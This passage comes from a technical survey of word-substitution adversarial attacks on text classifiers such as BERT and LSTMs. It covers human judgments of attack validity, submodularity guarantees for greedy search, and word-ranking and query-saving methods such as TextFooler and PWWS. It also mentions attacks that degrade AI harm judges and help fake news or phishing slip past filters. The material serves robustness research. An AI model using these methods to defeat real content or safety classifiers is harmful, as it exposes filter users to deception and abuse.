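| SNLI | no rating | 94.5% → 7.2% | 69.8% |
| MNLI | no rating | 95.1% → 14.8% | 82.7% |

The word-vector filter accounted for most of the drop in successful attacks. Without it, even requiring a sentence similarity of 0.98 stopped few attacks. This is convenient for the set formulation because the word-vector filter acts on one position at a time, so the attacker can apply it before the search and keep the simple product of candidate sets.

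Hauser and colleagues went further and judged individual replacements. They collected 100 replacements in context from each of four attacks on BERT, showed each to five workers with the changed word highlighted, and used a scale from 1 to 7. A replacement counted as valid if its average score was at least 5, or "somewhat agree". An attack counted as valid only if all its replacements were valid. If q is the share of valid replacements and p(i) is the probability that an attack changes i words, the estimated share of valid attacks is

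Σ p(i) qⁱ.

For TextFooler, q was about 24%, so the estimate is 24% for an attack that changes one word, 6% for two words and 1.4% for three. Hauser and colleagues concluded that between 96% and 99% of successes across all four attacks did not preserve the meaning.

The formula assumes that the replacements in one text are independent. Hauser and colleagues acknowledge that this is false but argue that the assumption makes the estimate too high, partly because readers are less likely to accept several changes together. The estimate could also be too low, because some texts may have many words with good synonyms, and valid replacements would then cluster in those texts. If they clustered perfectly, about 24% of TextFooler's successes would be valid, rather than 4%.

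A bigger issue is that a text can lose some of its meaning and still deserve its original label. If "pie" becomes "pizza" in a film review, the review misstates the plot but is no more positive or negative than before. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, tested the label directly. Their 378 participants judged original and altered texts from nine attacks on sentiment classifiers, without knowing which were which. The table compares their results with the earlier estimates.

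| Attack | Valid replacements, Hauser and colleagues | Estimated valid attacks, Hauser and colleagues | Texts that people gave the original label, Dyrmishi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 24% | about 4% | 85.9% |
| PWWS | 13% | slightly under 4% | 74.8% |
| BERT-Attack | 7% | under 2% | 71.1% |
| BAE | 3% | about 1% | 55.4% |
| No attack | – | – | 88.8% |

Both studies rank the four attacks in the same order but suggest very different levels of failure. TextFooler changes the meaning of most texts in some way, yet people label its output almost as accurately as the originals, and Dyrmishi and colleagues found no significant difference. Most of its successes against sentiment classifiers therefore still look like real classifier errors. This conclusion does not extend to BAE, because random guessing would have matched the original label about half the time.

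Altered texts can be tested on more than their labels. Dyrmishi and colleagues argue that a fake news item or phishing message has to fool its readers as well as the filter. Their participants recognised 60% of the altered texts as the work of a computer.

Loosening the filters makes the labels less reliable. Zang and colleagues relaxed the limits in Alzantot and colleagues' attack until its success rate against BERT on SST-2 rose from 66% to 84%. People then gave the original label to 56.5% of the altered sentences, down from 74.5%. They gave it to 90% of unaltered sentences.

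*PromptRobust* (2023) reports on attacks that alter the instructions to a language model, with settings adjusted to preserve meaning. Five volunteers judged 100 altered prompts and accepted at least 85% for each type of attack. This suggests that careful settings can reduce invalid changes, although the panel was small and instructions are different from reviews.

Human checks are expensive, so researchers have started to use language models as judges. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Validity of Word-level Adversarial Attacks with Large Language Models*, propose using them both to evaluate altered texts and to improve them. However, *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) finds that attacks can push model judges' accuracy, measured against human labels, close to chance on a different task, deciding whether a model's output is harmful. Judging whether a substitution preserves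 meaning may be easier, but model judges should be checked against human judgments on that task before anyone relies on them.

### What remains under strict filters

Hauser and colleagues do not conclude that these attacks are worthless, but they would rather see a success rate of 10% to 20% with valid examples and a good analysis than one of 80% to 90% with nonsense. Morris and colleagues found a valid example using their strict filters. BERT classified "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" as negative, but changing "film" to "films" made the prediction positive, though a reader would still take the sentence as negative.

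Researchers still disagree about how strict the limits should be. Hauser and colleagues object that the limits of 0.9 and 0.98 also exclude many replacements that people accept. With limits of 0.7 for words and 0.85 for sentences, always comparing with the original text, TextFooler succeeded on 23% of AG News items and 43% of Yelp reviews. Raising the limits to 0.8 and 0.9 reduced these rates to 8% and 11%. A success rate under "strict" filters is therefore hard to interpret unless the limits are also given.

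Strict filters also leave fewer examples for adversarial training. From 9,595 film reviews, TextFooler produced 7,382 successful examples, while Morris and colleagues' strict version produced 825. Neither set made BERT significantly more robust when added to its training data. Zang and colleagues had slightly more success when they added 692 altered sentences to an LSTM's training data. The success rates of three attacks fell by 3.5 to 5.1 percentage points when they selected only valid examples by hand, and by 2.9 to 3.5 points when they used the same number of unselected examples.

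## Diminishing returns and the guarantee for greedy search

Greedy search makes the single change that raises the score most, keeps it and repeats. In the "I love this movie" example, it stops at 0.40, although another text reaches 0.60, because "picture" raises the score only a little in the original text but a lot once "favor" is in place. Mathematicians proved in 1978 that greedy search always achieves at least a fixed share of the best possible improvement if replacements never lower the score and never become more useful after others have been made. Real classifiers rarely meet these conditions exactly, yet greedy attacks often do well against them, so the theory can explain only part of the attacks' success.

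### What diminishing returns means

Suppose a spam filter looks for four warning signs and scores a text by the number of different signs it finds. The original text has none of them, and the attacker wants the filter to label it as spam. Replacement A adds signs 1 and 2, replacement B adds signs 3 and 4, and replacement C adds signs 1 and 3.

| Replacements already made | Score without C | Score with C | Gain from C |
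|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| A | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| A and B | 4 | 4 | 0 |

C becomes less useful as the set grows, because the other replacements have already introduced its signs. A set function F is submodular if this is true of every element and every pair of sets, one inside the other:

F(X ∪ {e}) − F(X) ≥ F(Y ∪ {e}) − F(Y), whenever X ⊆ Y and e is not in Y.

The number of signs is also monotone, since no replacement removes a sign.

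Lei and colleagues list an equivalent condition that is easier to check because it involves only two additions at a time:

F(X ∪ {a}) + F(X ∪ {b}) ≥ F(X ∪ {a, b}) + F(X).

A single exception to diminishing returns makes a function non-submodular, and the film example has one. Substituting "picture" gains 0.05 on the original text but 0.40 once "favor" has been substituted. The gain from "film" does shrink, from 0.15 on the original text to 0.10 after "like" has been substituted. The function defined on sets of positions isn't submodular either, because changing position 4 gains 0.15 alone and 0.30 after position 2 has been changed.

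### The guarantee under a limit on the number of changes

Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher (1978) proved the main result in *An analysis of approximations for maximizing submodular set functions—I*. If F is monotone and submodular, and the only constraint is that the set has at most m elements, greedy search achieves at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the best value.

The proof measures all values from the starting score, so that F(∅) = 0. Let O be the best set of at most m elements and let S be the greedy set at some step. Because F is monotone, adding all of O to S would give a score of at least F(O), and so a gain of at least F(O) − F(S). By submodularity, the gains from adding each element of O to S separately sum to at least as much. O has at most m elements, so at least one of them gains (F(O) − F(S))/m or more. Greedy search takes the element with the largest gain, so it gains at least that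 much.

Each step therefore closes at least 1/m of the remaining gap. After m steps, the remaining gap is at most

(1 − 1/m)ᵐ × F(O),

which is always less than F(O)/e, or about 37% of the best value.

The guarantee is stronger with only a few changes, at 75% for two and 70% for three. In the spam filter example, greedy search can do as badly as the 75% guaranteed for two changes. All three replacements gain 2 at the first step. If the search picks C, either of the others then adds 1, for a total of 3, while A and B together score 4. The analysis holds however ties are broken, according to the lecture notes *Optimization of submodular functions*.

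No polynomial-time method can guarantee a larger share in every case unless P = NP, which most computer scientists believe to be false. Chekuri, Calinescu and Vondrák (2007) cite this limit in *Maximizing a Submodular Set Function subject to a Matroid Constraint*.

The guarantee sets a minimum for how much greedy search raises the wrong label's score, but an attack succeeds only if the predicted label changes. Suppose the wrong label's score starts at 0.10 and the prediction flips above 0.50. If the best allowed text reaches 0.60, greedy search is only guaranteed to reach about 0.42. The best text has to reach about 0.73 before the guarantee ensures a flip. Greedy search can therefore miss a successful attack even when the classifier's score is exactly submodular.

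### One substitute per position

The proof assumes that greedy search can add any element of the best set at any step. The partition constraint breaks this assumption, because once the search has chosen "like" for position 2, it can no longer add "favor" there. Fisher, Nemhauser and Wolsey (1978) showed in the sequel, *An analysis of approximations for maximizing submodular set functions II*, that under such constraints greedy search is still guaranteed to reach at least half of the best possible value.

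To see why, compare each substitute in the best set O with the one that greedy search chose for the same position. Both were available when the search made its choice, so its own pick gained at least as much. Because returns diminish, the rejected substitute would gain no more if the attacker added it at the end. All the substitutes in O together can therefore add no more to the final greedy set S than the search gained in total:

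F(O) ≤ F(S ∪ O) ≤ F(S) + F(S) = 2F(S).

Plain greedy search can do this badly. Suppose a filter checks for two signs, where "like" and "film" each introduce sign 1 and "favor" introduces sign 2. If the search picks "like" first, it can no longer pick "favor", and "film" adds nothing, so the score stays at 1. Picking "favor" and "film" would have scored 2.

Liu and colleagues state that ordinary greedy search achieves 1 − 1/e under the partition constraint, but that guarantee applies to the simpler problem with only a size limit. Under the partition constraint, the guarantee is one half, with or without an edit limit. The difference is large for an attacker. If the wrong label's score starts at 0.10, a guarantee of one half ensures a flip only if the best text reaches 0.90.

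More elaborate methods do achieve 1 − 1/e under the partition constraint. Chekuri and colleagues did so for a restricted class of functions, and in 2008 they and Martin Pál extended the result to every monotone submodular function. Their continuous greedy algorithm selects fractions of many elements at once, then rounds the fractions to an actual set. *Monotone Submodular Maximization over a Matroid via Non-Oblivious Local Search* (Filmus and Ward, 2012) avoids the rounding by running greedy search and then local search, both on a related function instead of the objective itself. These methods poorly suit an attacker with a small query budget, because evaluating a fractional selection, for example, normally requires averaging the scores of many random texts.

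Greedy search has a better guarantee when returns diminish only slightly. Conforti and Cornuéjols showed in 1984 that the guarantee of one half becomes 1/(1 + c), where the curvature c is the largest fraction of initial gain that any element can lose. If gains never shrink, c is 0 and greedy search finds the best set.

All these results require a monotone function, but a real substitution can lower the score. For submodular functions that are not monotone, Liu and colleagues cite a much weaker guarantee. With n positions and one substitute allowed at each, it is

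(1/α)(1 − e^(−α/n)),

where α limits how quickly the function can change. This is never more than 1/n, so for a 20-word text it is at most 5%.

Lei and colleagues avoid both problems by choosing positions instead of substitutes. Their f is monotone and the edit limit is the only constraint, so greedy search would have the full 63% guarantee if f were also submodular. However, computing a single value of f can take a huge number of queries.

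### Lei and colleagues' theorem for convolutional networks

Lei and colleagues say in the abstract of their conference paper that they prove f is submodular for "some popular neural network text classifiers", but the theorems apply to heavily simplified versions of those classifiers.

A convolutional network uses filters to score how well each short window of words matches a learned pattern. To compute a score, the network multiplies the word vectors by the filter's weights, adds a constant and applies a fixed activation function that never decreases. It then keeps only each filter's highest score in the text, a step called max pooling, and outputs a weighted sum of these maxima. This resembles the spam filter, because each of the network's filters detects one sign, and a second occurrence changes the output only if it scores higher.

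The theorem has four premises:

- The windows do not overlap, so each replacement affects only one window.
- The weights in the final sum are not negative. A negative weight would reverse the submodularity inequality for its filter.
- The network has no softmax step, so its output is the weighted sum and not a probability. It also has no dropout, a technique that randomly switches off some of a network's units.
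- No replacement lowers the score of any filter, so a replacement can never remove a filter's strongest match.

If a filter's strongest match so far is M, a replacement that produces a match of strength v gains v − M when v is larger than M, and nothing otherwise. Further changes never lower M, so they never increase this gain. A sum over filters with non-negative weights therefore also has diminishing returns.

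This argument is correct if each window contains one word and each position has one substitute. Lei and colleagues also claim the result for longer windows and for several substitutes per position, but both extensions are false.

They call the case of longer windows "essentially the same", but returns can increase there even when all four premises hold. Suppose two windows contain two words each, and a single filter adds up the scores of the words in a window. The first window scores 0 and the second scores 1.5, so the network outputs 1.5. Each word in the first window has a substitute that adds 1. Changing either word alone gains nothing, because 1 is less than 1.5. Changing both raises the first window to 2, so the second change gains 0.5.

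When a position has several substitutes, the best one can depend on the choices made at other positions. Suppose the attacker can change position A to introduce either signs 1 and 2, worth one point each, or sign 3, worth 1.5 points. A change at position B can introduce only sign 1, and a change at position C only sign 2. The values of f are as follows.

| Positions the attacker may change | Best score | Gain from also changing C |
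|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| A and B | 2.5 | 1.0 |

With A alone, the best choice is signs 1 and 2. Adding C gives 2.5, because A can switch to sign 3 while C introduces sign 2. If B is also available, all three signs can be reached and adding C gives 3.5. The published proof does not account for such cases because it treats the difference between two maxima as the maximum of the differences.

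If windows are one word long and the elements are substitutes instead of positions, the output is submodular even with several candidates per position, because each filter takes the strongest match among the chosen substitutes. Greedy search over substitutes then has a weaker guarantee of one half.

### Their theorem for recurrent networks

The other theorem is about a recurrent network whose memory is a single number, h. At each word, the network updates this number:

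new h = φ(w × old h + v).

Here v is a number computed from the current word's vector, w is a fixed weight and φ is the activation function. The output is the final h multiplied by another weight, y. Lei and colleagues prove that f is submodular if w and y are positive and φ is concave and non-decreasing, meaning its curve never falls or becomes steeper.

For example, suppose w and y are 1, the memory starts at 0, and φ caps its input at 3. Every original word has v = 0 and every substitute has v = 2. One replacement produces an output of 2 and two produce 3, so the first replacement adds 2 and the second adds 1.

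The proof follows the effect of one replacement through the rest of the text. The replacement raises the memory, and later steps pass that rise on to the output. Any other replacement pushes the memory towards a flatter part of the curve, so the same rise has a smaller effect by the end. Having several substitutes does not complicate the proof, because with one memory unit and a positive w, the substitute with the largest v is always the best choice, whatever the attacker does at other positions.

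### The networks they actually attacked

Lei and colleagues say that the classifiers in their experiments "echo our theoretical analysis", but those networks break most of the premises.

| Premise of the theorem | Network they attacked |
|---|---|
| Convolutional: windows do not overlap, and the proof works only for one-word windows | Windows of three words, which overlap in the standard design |
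| Convolutional: final weights are not negative | An ordinary final layer, whose weights can have either sign |
| Convolutional: no softmax and no dropout | The objective was a probability, and 5% dropout stayed on during the attack |
| Convolutional: no replacement lowers any filter's score | Up to 15 substitutes per word, filtered for meaning and grammar |
| Recurrent: one hidden unit | An LSTM with 512 hidden units |
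| Recurrent: concave activation | LSTMs normally use S-shaped activations, which are steeper in the middle than at either end |

The number of hidden units is probably the most serious mismatch. With many units and weights of either sign, a network can respond strongly to two words together while hardly responding to either one alone, as the invented classifier does with "favor" and "picture". Dropout can also give the same text a different score each time, and Lei and colleagues suggest that this noise can hide the effect of a single replacement.

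The theorems therefore provide no guarantee for the attacks in the same paper. They are better read as evidence that some features of these networks, such as max pooling and activations that level off, encourage diminishing returns.

### Tests on real classifiers

Liu and colleagues found a counterexample in BERT, trained on IMDB. The score is the probability of "negative", in millionths.

| Replacements | Score (millionths) | Gain from adding "get" |
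|---|---|---|
| None | 24.32 | – |
| "get" | 27.24 | 2.92 |
| "cinema" | 26.64 | – |
| "cinema" and "get" | 31.41 | 4.77 |

*Effective and Imperceptible Adversarial Textual Attack via Multi-objectivization* contains another counterexample to diminishing returns, from BERT on the short MR reviews. Adding one replacement to a small set raises the score by 0.0024, while adding it to a larger set that contains the small one raises the score by 0.0281. The larger set also has a lower score than the smaller one, so the function isn't monotone either.

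In a broader test, Liu and colleagues took 100 random texts from each of three datasets. The victim models were a convolutional network for AG News, a bidirectional LSTM for SST-2, and BERT for IMDB. Only one of the 300 texts, from SST-2, had a submodular objective. They conclude that the objective in these attacks is almost certainly non-submodular in general.

That conclusion is probably right, but the test is hard to interpret because Liu and colleagues' paper does not describe which sets they compared. The main README of their code repository, *NLP Attack LocalSearch*, covers only the experiments that compare search methods.

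An exact test is extremely strict. A text with 20 positions and one substitute at each has about a million versions, and the pairwise condition contains about 50 million inequalities. A single failed inequality makes the function non-submodular, even if the excess is only a few millionths, as in the BERT example. The count of 299 failures therefore doesn't show how large the failures were.

Sets that break the partition constraint cause another difficulty, because Liu and colleagues assign them the value 0 elsewhere in the paper. Suppose a position has three candidates. Adding the third to a set that contains one of the others reduces a positive score to 0, while adding it to a set that contains both leaves the score at 0. The gain is therefore larger for the larger set, which violates submodularity whatever the classifier does. If the test included such sets, almost any text with three candidates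 at one position would have failed.

### When increasing returns do no harm

A failure of submodularity does not always hurt greedy search. With two labels, the score margin is the logit, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of the wrong label. Suppose the logit starts at −4 and each of two replacements adds 2.

| Replacements | Logit | Probability | Gain in probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | 0.018 | – |
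| 1 | −2 | 0.119 | 0.101 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.381 |

The second replacement raises the probability almost four times as much as the first, so the probability is not submodular. Greedy search is still optimal here. When each replacement adds a fixed amount to the logit, taking the largest amounts first gives the largest total for any number of changes. The partition constraint doesn't change this, because the search takes the best substitute at each position.

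The logit and the probability rank texts in the same order, so greedy search makes the same choices with either. Any guarantee that holds for the logit therefore also covers an attacker who sees only probabilities. This is true even if the probability is not submodular, since submodularity depends on the sizes of the gains, which change with the scale. If the logit is monotone and submodular and starts at −4, the 63% guarantee ensures that greedy search flips the label whenever the best allowed text has a logit above about 2.3, or a probability above 0.91.

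The curve that converts logits to probabilities gets steeper up to 0.50, and an attack on a two-label classifier stays in that range until it succeeds. Even a classifier whose logit was an exact sum of separate word effects would therefore show increasing returns in probability. Many of the 299 failures could have this harmless cause.

Lei and colleagues show that a linear approximation of the classifier, based on its gradients, always gives such a sum, which makes the best positions easy to find. However, replacing a word is often too large a change for the approximation to be accurate.

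Changing the scale does not fix every example. Greedy search picks "like" before "favor" because "like" scores higher alone. This is true on any increasing scale, so the search still ends at 0.40. The BERT counterexample also holds in logits, where "get" gains 0.113 alone and 0.165 after "cinema". If the two effects had simply added up in logits, "get" would have raised the probability by 3.20 millionths after "cinema", but it raised it by 4.77. Most of the increase in its gain therefore comes from an interaction between the two words, not from the scale. The interaction is still tiny compared with what the attack needs, since the logit starts at −10.6 and both replacements together raise it by only 0.26.

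### Weak submodularity

A function can fall slightly short of submodularity and still have a guarantee. Weak submodularity measures the shortfall with a number γ between 0 and 1, called the submodularity ratio. For a monotone function F, it is the largest γ up to 1 for which

sum of the individual gains ≥ γ × joint gain

is true for every starting set and every group of additions. The individual gains come from adding each element alone to the starting set, and the joint gain comes from adding the whole group. A submodular function has γ = 1.

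The earlier proof needs only one change. The elements of the best set have individual gains that add up to at least γ times the remaining gap, so each greedy step closes at least γ/m of it. After m steps under a size limit, greedy search has achieved at least

1 − e^(−γ)

of the best value. This is 63% for γ = 1, 39% for γ = 0.5 and 10% for γ = 0.1.

The result again depends heavily on whether the attacker measures gains in probability or in logits. In the example that starts at a logit of −4, the individual gains in probability add up to 0.202 and the joint gain is 0.482, so γ is 0.42 and the guarantee is only 34%. If the logit starts at −10 and five replacements add 2 each, γ falls to about 0.003 and the guarantee to 0.3%. Greedy search is optimal in both cases, and γ is 1 if the attacker measures the gains in logits. A low γ for probabilities is therefore no reason to expect greedy search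 to fail.

For "get" and "cinema", the individual gains in logits add up to 80% of the joint gain. If no other combination were worse, γ would be 0.80 and the guarantee would be 55%, not far below the full 63%. But γ depends on the worst combination in the whole text, which may be worse than this pair. Finding it can require scoring every possible text, and an attacker with all those scores would already know the best attack.

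This guarantee does not carry over directly to the partition constraint. The proof for that constraint compares the gain from one substitute at two stages of the search, whereas γ compares individual and joint gains at the same stage. Even when γ is fairly high, some substitutes could become much more useful later in the search.

Liu and colleagues measure the shortfall with a difference instead of a ratio. Their submodularity index is the smallest value, over the sets considered, of the sum of the individual gains minus the joint gain. The index is never negative for a submodular function. In the example that starts at −4, it is −0.28 for probabilities. They use the index in a guarantee for a search that can also undo earlier changes.

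### Are attacks on transformers approximately submodular?

BERT is a transformer, a network in which each word's representation depends directly on the other words in the text. Yoo and colleagues suggest that attacks on transformers may be approximately submodular, and they point to a 2019 image attack that used diminishing returns to save queries. They say the idea comes from their earlier discussion of results, but they never mention submodularity there, and they do not measure it.

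The success rates from Yoo and colleagues allow a rough test. If returns nearly diminish, greedy search should succeed almost as often as the best of the more thorough searches. If this property is particular to transformers, the gap should be smaller on BERT than on an LSTM. The table uses the six settings in which they attacked both models without a query limit.

| Dataset and source of candidates | BERT: greedy → best search | Gap (points) | LSTM: greedy → best search | Gap (points) |
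|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp, word vectors | 39.5% → 47.2% | 7.7 | 53.0% → 54.9% | 1.9 |
| Yelp, HowNet | 93.2% → 96.6% | 3.4 | 98.2% → 98.8% | 0.6 |
| Yelp, WordNet | 63.2% → 74.9% | 11.7 | 80.0% → 84.4% | 4.4 |
| MR, word vectors | 20.6% → 21.8% | 1.2 | 38.4% → 39.0% | 0.6 |
| MR, HowNet | 78.6% → 82.4% | 3.8 | 87.6% → 89.0% | 1.4 |
| MR, WordNet | 59.4% → 65.8% | 6.4 | 74.2% → 76.6% | 2.4 |

Greedy search does well on both models, but it falls further short of the best success rate on BERT than on the LSTM in all six settings. It reaches 84% to 96% of that rate on BERT and 95% to 99% on the LSTM. If anything, this suggests that word effects interact more strongly in BERT.

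The test is indirect, though. BERT is harder to fool, so more of its texts may lie close to the point where a slightly better search would succeed. Even the best search may not be optimal, so a small gap could mean that all the searches miss the same attacks. Researchers could settle the question by taking short texts with few candidates, scoring every combination on both models, and comparing the values of γ in logits.

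## Ranking the words and changing them one at a time

Greedy search often comes close to the success rate of more thorough searches, but testing every remaining change at every step takes many queries. Most greedy attacks therefore estimate at the start how much each word matters, then change the words one at a time, starting with the most important. This saves most of the queries, but the estimates can become inaccurate as soon as the first word changes.

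### Full greedy search and ranked search

Full greedy search tests every candidate at every unchanged position before each change. For 20 words with ten candidates each, the first round takes 200 queries. The next takes 190, because one position is already settled, and the last takes 10. The total is at most

10 × (20 + 19 + … + 1) = 2,100 queries.

Ranked search first estimates the importance of each position, usually with one query per word. It then goes through the positions from most to least important, testing the candidates at each one and keeping the best. For a 20-word text with 10 candidates per word, this takes at most 20 + (20 × 10) = 220 queries, so the attack tests only a tiny share of the 11²⁰ possible texts.

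Both searches stop when the label changes. If four changes are enough, full greedy search takes up to 740 queries and ranked search up to 60. The worst-case gap widens for longer texts because the maximum for full greedy search grows with the square of the number of words, while the maximum for ranked search grows in proportion to it. Yoo and colleagues confirmed this difference in experiments. For 200 words, the maximums are 201,000 and 2,200 queries.

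In the example "I love this movie", full greedy search takes six queries to reach "I like this film", which scores 0.40, and misses "I favor this picture", which scores 0.60.

If ranked search puts "love" first, it ends at 0.40, the same as full greedy search, but takes eight queries instead of six because it also measures "I" and "this", which have no candidates. If it puts "movie" first, it replaces it with "film" and then chooses "favor" over "like" because "favor" works better with "film", which gives 0.45. Ranked search can therefore beat full greedy search by luck, but neither order flips the label here.

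### Ways to measure importance

TextFooler deletes each word in turn from the original text and measures how far the probability of the true label falls:

importance of word i = P(true label, full text) − P(true label, text without word i).

If deleting a word changes the predicted label, Jin and colleagues add the rise in the new label's probability to the word's score. With two labels, this only doubles the largest drops, so it cannot change the order. TextFooler then removes stop words from the list, after it has used queries to score them.

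At each position on the list, TextFooler tests the candidates in the current text, which includes all earlier changes. If some of them flip the label, it chooses the one that leaves the text most similar to the original. Otherwise it keeps the candidate that lowers the true label's probability most, if any does. (The paper's pseudocode supports what Hauser and colleagues reported about the similarity filter, although its prose describes a comparison with the original text.)

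Ranking the words in an IMDB review of average length takes about 215 queries. That is 19% of TextFooler's average total against BERT and 41% against a convolutional network, which is easier to fool. Ranking takes a larger share of the queries when an attack needs fewer changes.

Deletion also pushes the neighbouring words together and can leave a broken sentence. Some attacks instead replace the word with a token that stands for an unknown word, which also takes one query per word. Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi (2021), in *A Strong Baseline for Query Efficient Attacks in a Black Box Setting*, object to both methods because each changes the text's meaning during the ranking, and the attacker cannot tell whether the score moved because the word mattered or because the text had become strange.

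Neither method considers which substitutes are available. A word may matter a great deal to the classifier while none of its synonyms has any effect. PWWS, short for probability weighted word saliency, tries to fix this. Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*, compute two numbers for each word. The saliency is the drop in the true label's probability when an unknown token replaces the word. The other number is the drop caused by the word's best substitute. PWWS applies the softmax function to the saliencies and multiplies the two:

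priority of word i = softmax(saliency)ᵢ × drop from the best substitute for word i.

The softmax gives saliency little influence on the order. Two saliencies can differ by at most 1, so their weights can differ by at most a factor of e, about 2.7. If the saliencies differ by 0.10, the weights differ by only 11%. The order therefore depends mostly on the effect of each word's best substitute.

PWWS tests every candidate before it changes anything, which takes 220 queries on the 20-word text. After that, it needs only one query per change, because it has already chosen a substitute for every position.

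An attacker with white-box access can rank all the words at once by the size of the gradient for each word's vector, which takes one forward and one backward pass through the network. The documentation of TextAttack, a software package that contains many published attacks, lists this ranking for A2T, an attack designed to produce examples for adversarial training quickly. In the tests reported in *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text*, BAE, which also uses ranked search, took roughly three to four times as many queries as A2T. It also lowered accuracy more, in one case from 76.8% to 27.6%, while A2T lowered it to 44.3%. The two attacks differ in more than their rankings.

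Maheshwary and colleagues rank words without deleting any. They train a separate model that gives each word an attention weight, which measures how much the word contributes to that model's own prediction. To imitate an attacker who lacks the victim's training data, they train this model on other texts, such as Yelp reviews for an attack on an IMDB classifier. Computing the weights requires no queries to the victim model.

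They then estimate how much the substitutes at each position can do. A hashing method sorts the altered texts into groups by their sentence-encoder vectors. It draws five random directions and records whether each vector points towards or away from each one. Texts with the same five answers go into the same group, and the attack queries only one text per group. If two vectors are at an angle θ (in radians), they share a group with probability

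(1 − θ/π)⁵.

For a cosine similarity of 0.95, this is about 59%. The attack repeats the sorting 15 times with new directions and uses the round with the fewest groups. A word's importance is its attention weight multiplied by the largest drop among the tested texts.

Maheshwary and colleagues report that their attack uses 75% fewer queries on average than earlier attacks and lowers the success rate by less than 2%. But two of the four attacks they compared it with were population-based searches, which use far more queries than ranked search. Hashing still requires at least one query for each position with candidates, so it saves queries mainly when compared with rankings like PWWS that test every substitute.

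The table gives the cost for 20 words with ten candidates each, not counting the query for the original text.

| Ranking | Queries before the first change | Most queries in total |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0 | 200 |
| Deletion or unknown token | 20 | 220 |
| PWWS | 220 | 239 |
| Gradient size | one pass, with white-box access | 200 and the pass |
| Attention with hashing | 20 to 200 | 220 to 400 |

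### How much the order matters

Jin and colleagues tested TextFooler's ranking by changing words in random order while keeping the share of changed words the same. Most attacks then failed, and BERT's accuracy under attack rose from 11.5% to 68.3% on short film reviews, from 12.5% to 80.8% on AG News and from 4.0% to 59.2% on SNLI.

The ranking looks much less important in Ren and colleagues' comparison. They attacked two IMDB classifiers with the same WordNet candidates, replacing words in three different orders until the label changed.

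| Order | Convolutional network: accuracy after attack, words changed | LSTM: accuracy after attack, words changed |
|---|---|---|
| As the words appear in the text | 10.0%, 15.1% | 3.6%, 4.3% |
| By saliency | 9.6%, 14.4% | 3.9%, 4.7% |
| PWWS | 5.5%, 3.8% | 2.0%, 3.4% |

Ranking words by saliency was hardly better than taking them from left to right, and on the LSTM it was slightly worse. Yoo and colleagues also found that a random order can work almost as well as deletion ranking when the attack is allowed to change every word.

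The main difference is probably the limit on changes. An attack that can continue through the whole text will eventually reach the useful words, so the order mostly affects how many words it changes and how many queries it uses. An attack with a fixed number of changes may use them up before it reaches those words. The limit does not explain why saliency ranking barely reduced the number of changed words in Ren and colleagues' test, where it should still have helped. The much better result for PWWS on the convolutional network suggests that the effect of the available substitutes is a better guide for ranking words than the effect of removing the word.

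### Importance measured before other words change

All these rankings measure a word's importance while every other word is unchanged, which can mislead. In the film review that used "terrible" three times, deleting one leaves two others, so each may look unimportant even if the three together decide the label. Once the attack has replaced two of them, the third may be the most important word in the text, but its rank stays the same. Other words may become less important during the attack, such as "not" in "not very good" once "good" has been changed.

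TextFooler is less affected by this problem because only its word order is out of date. It tests substitutes in the current text, so their scores account for earlier changes. If the score is monotone and submodular and there is no edit limit, this keeps the one-half guarantee for any word order, because the proof relies only on comparisons between substitutes at the same position.

PWWS has no such protection, because it also chooses the substitutes in advance. Suppose a spam filter gives 1.1 points for sign 1 and one point each for signs 2 and 3, counting each sign only once. One position can introduce sign 1 or sign 2, and another can introduce sign 1 or sign 3. PWWS chooses sign 1 for both and scores 1.1. TextFooler introduces sign 1 at one position and then chooses a different sign at the other, for a total of 2.1. With more positions of this kind, TextFooler's score can exceed that of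 PWWS by any factor.

Recent papers make similar criticisms of ranked search. According to *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025), replacing words in order of importance can lead to unnecessary changes. Its attack keeps several partly altered texts at once and can rank words with LIME, a method that removes random groups of words and fits a simple linear model to the resulting scores. LIME therefore measures a word in many contexts, but each context takes a query. Liang and colleagues also criticise methods that rank words in isolation, and their attack accounts for interactions between words when choosing what to change.

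An attacker could keep a deletion ranking up to date by recomputing it after every change. For the 20-word text, this would take at most 210 deletion queries and 200 candidate queries, far fewer than the 2,100 of full greedy search. But updating the ranking would not find "I favor this picture". Full greedy search also uses up-to-date scores, and it misses that text because it tests only one new change at a time.

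### Testing several words together

The gradient-guided attack by Lei and colleagues avoids this problem because it tests combinations of substitutes for five words in each round. It chooses the words using the Gauss-Southwell rule from continuous optimisation, which updates the variables with the largest gradients first. In the example, the attack would pick both "love" and "movie", score all the combinations and find the text that scores 0.60.

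Lei and colleagues compared three attacks on a convolutional network, all using the same candidates. Full greedy search chose each change by its effect on the score. The gradient method used a linear approximation to choose both the words to change and their substitutes. The table shows success rates when each attack could change up to 20% of the words.

| Dataset | Gradient method | Full greedy search | Gradient-guided greedy |
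|---|---|---|---|
| Fake and real news | 12.8% | 28.4% | 45.4% |
| Emails | 3.4% | 24.9% | 45.3% |
| Yelp | 9.1% | 45.0% | 55.9% |

Gradients seem to work well for finding important words but poorly for choosing their substitutes. At this limit, the gradient-guided attack took about a fifth to a third as long as full greedy search.

Testing words together may account for only part of the advantage over full greedy search. Lei and colleagues left dropout on, and the effect of changing five words at once is easier to distinguish from the resulting noise than the effect of changing one. A test with dropout off would have shown how much of the advantage came from the noise.

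The attack is also faster than its pseudocode suggests. In the pseudocode, one round can score up to 16⁵ texts, which is more than a million. Full greedy search on a 150-word review scores at most 2,250 texts per round, or fewer than 68,000 over the 30 rounds that a 20% limit allows. On Yelp, the gradient-guided attack finished in a quarter of the time, which it could not have done if it had scored a million texts per round. The filters must have left very few substitutes per word, or the program must have tried fewer combinations than the pseudocode describes. With two substitutes per word, a round has only 243 combinations.

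### Removing whole segments

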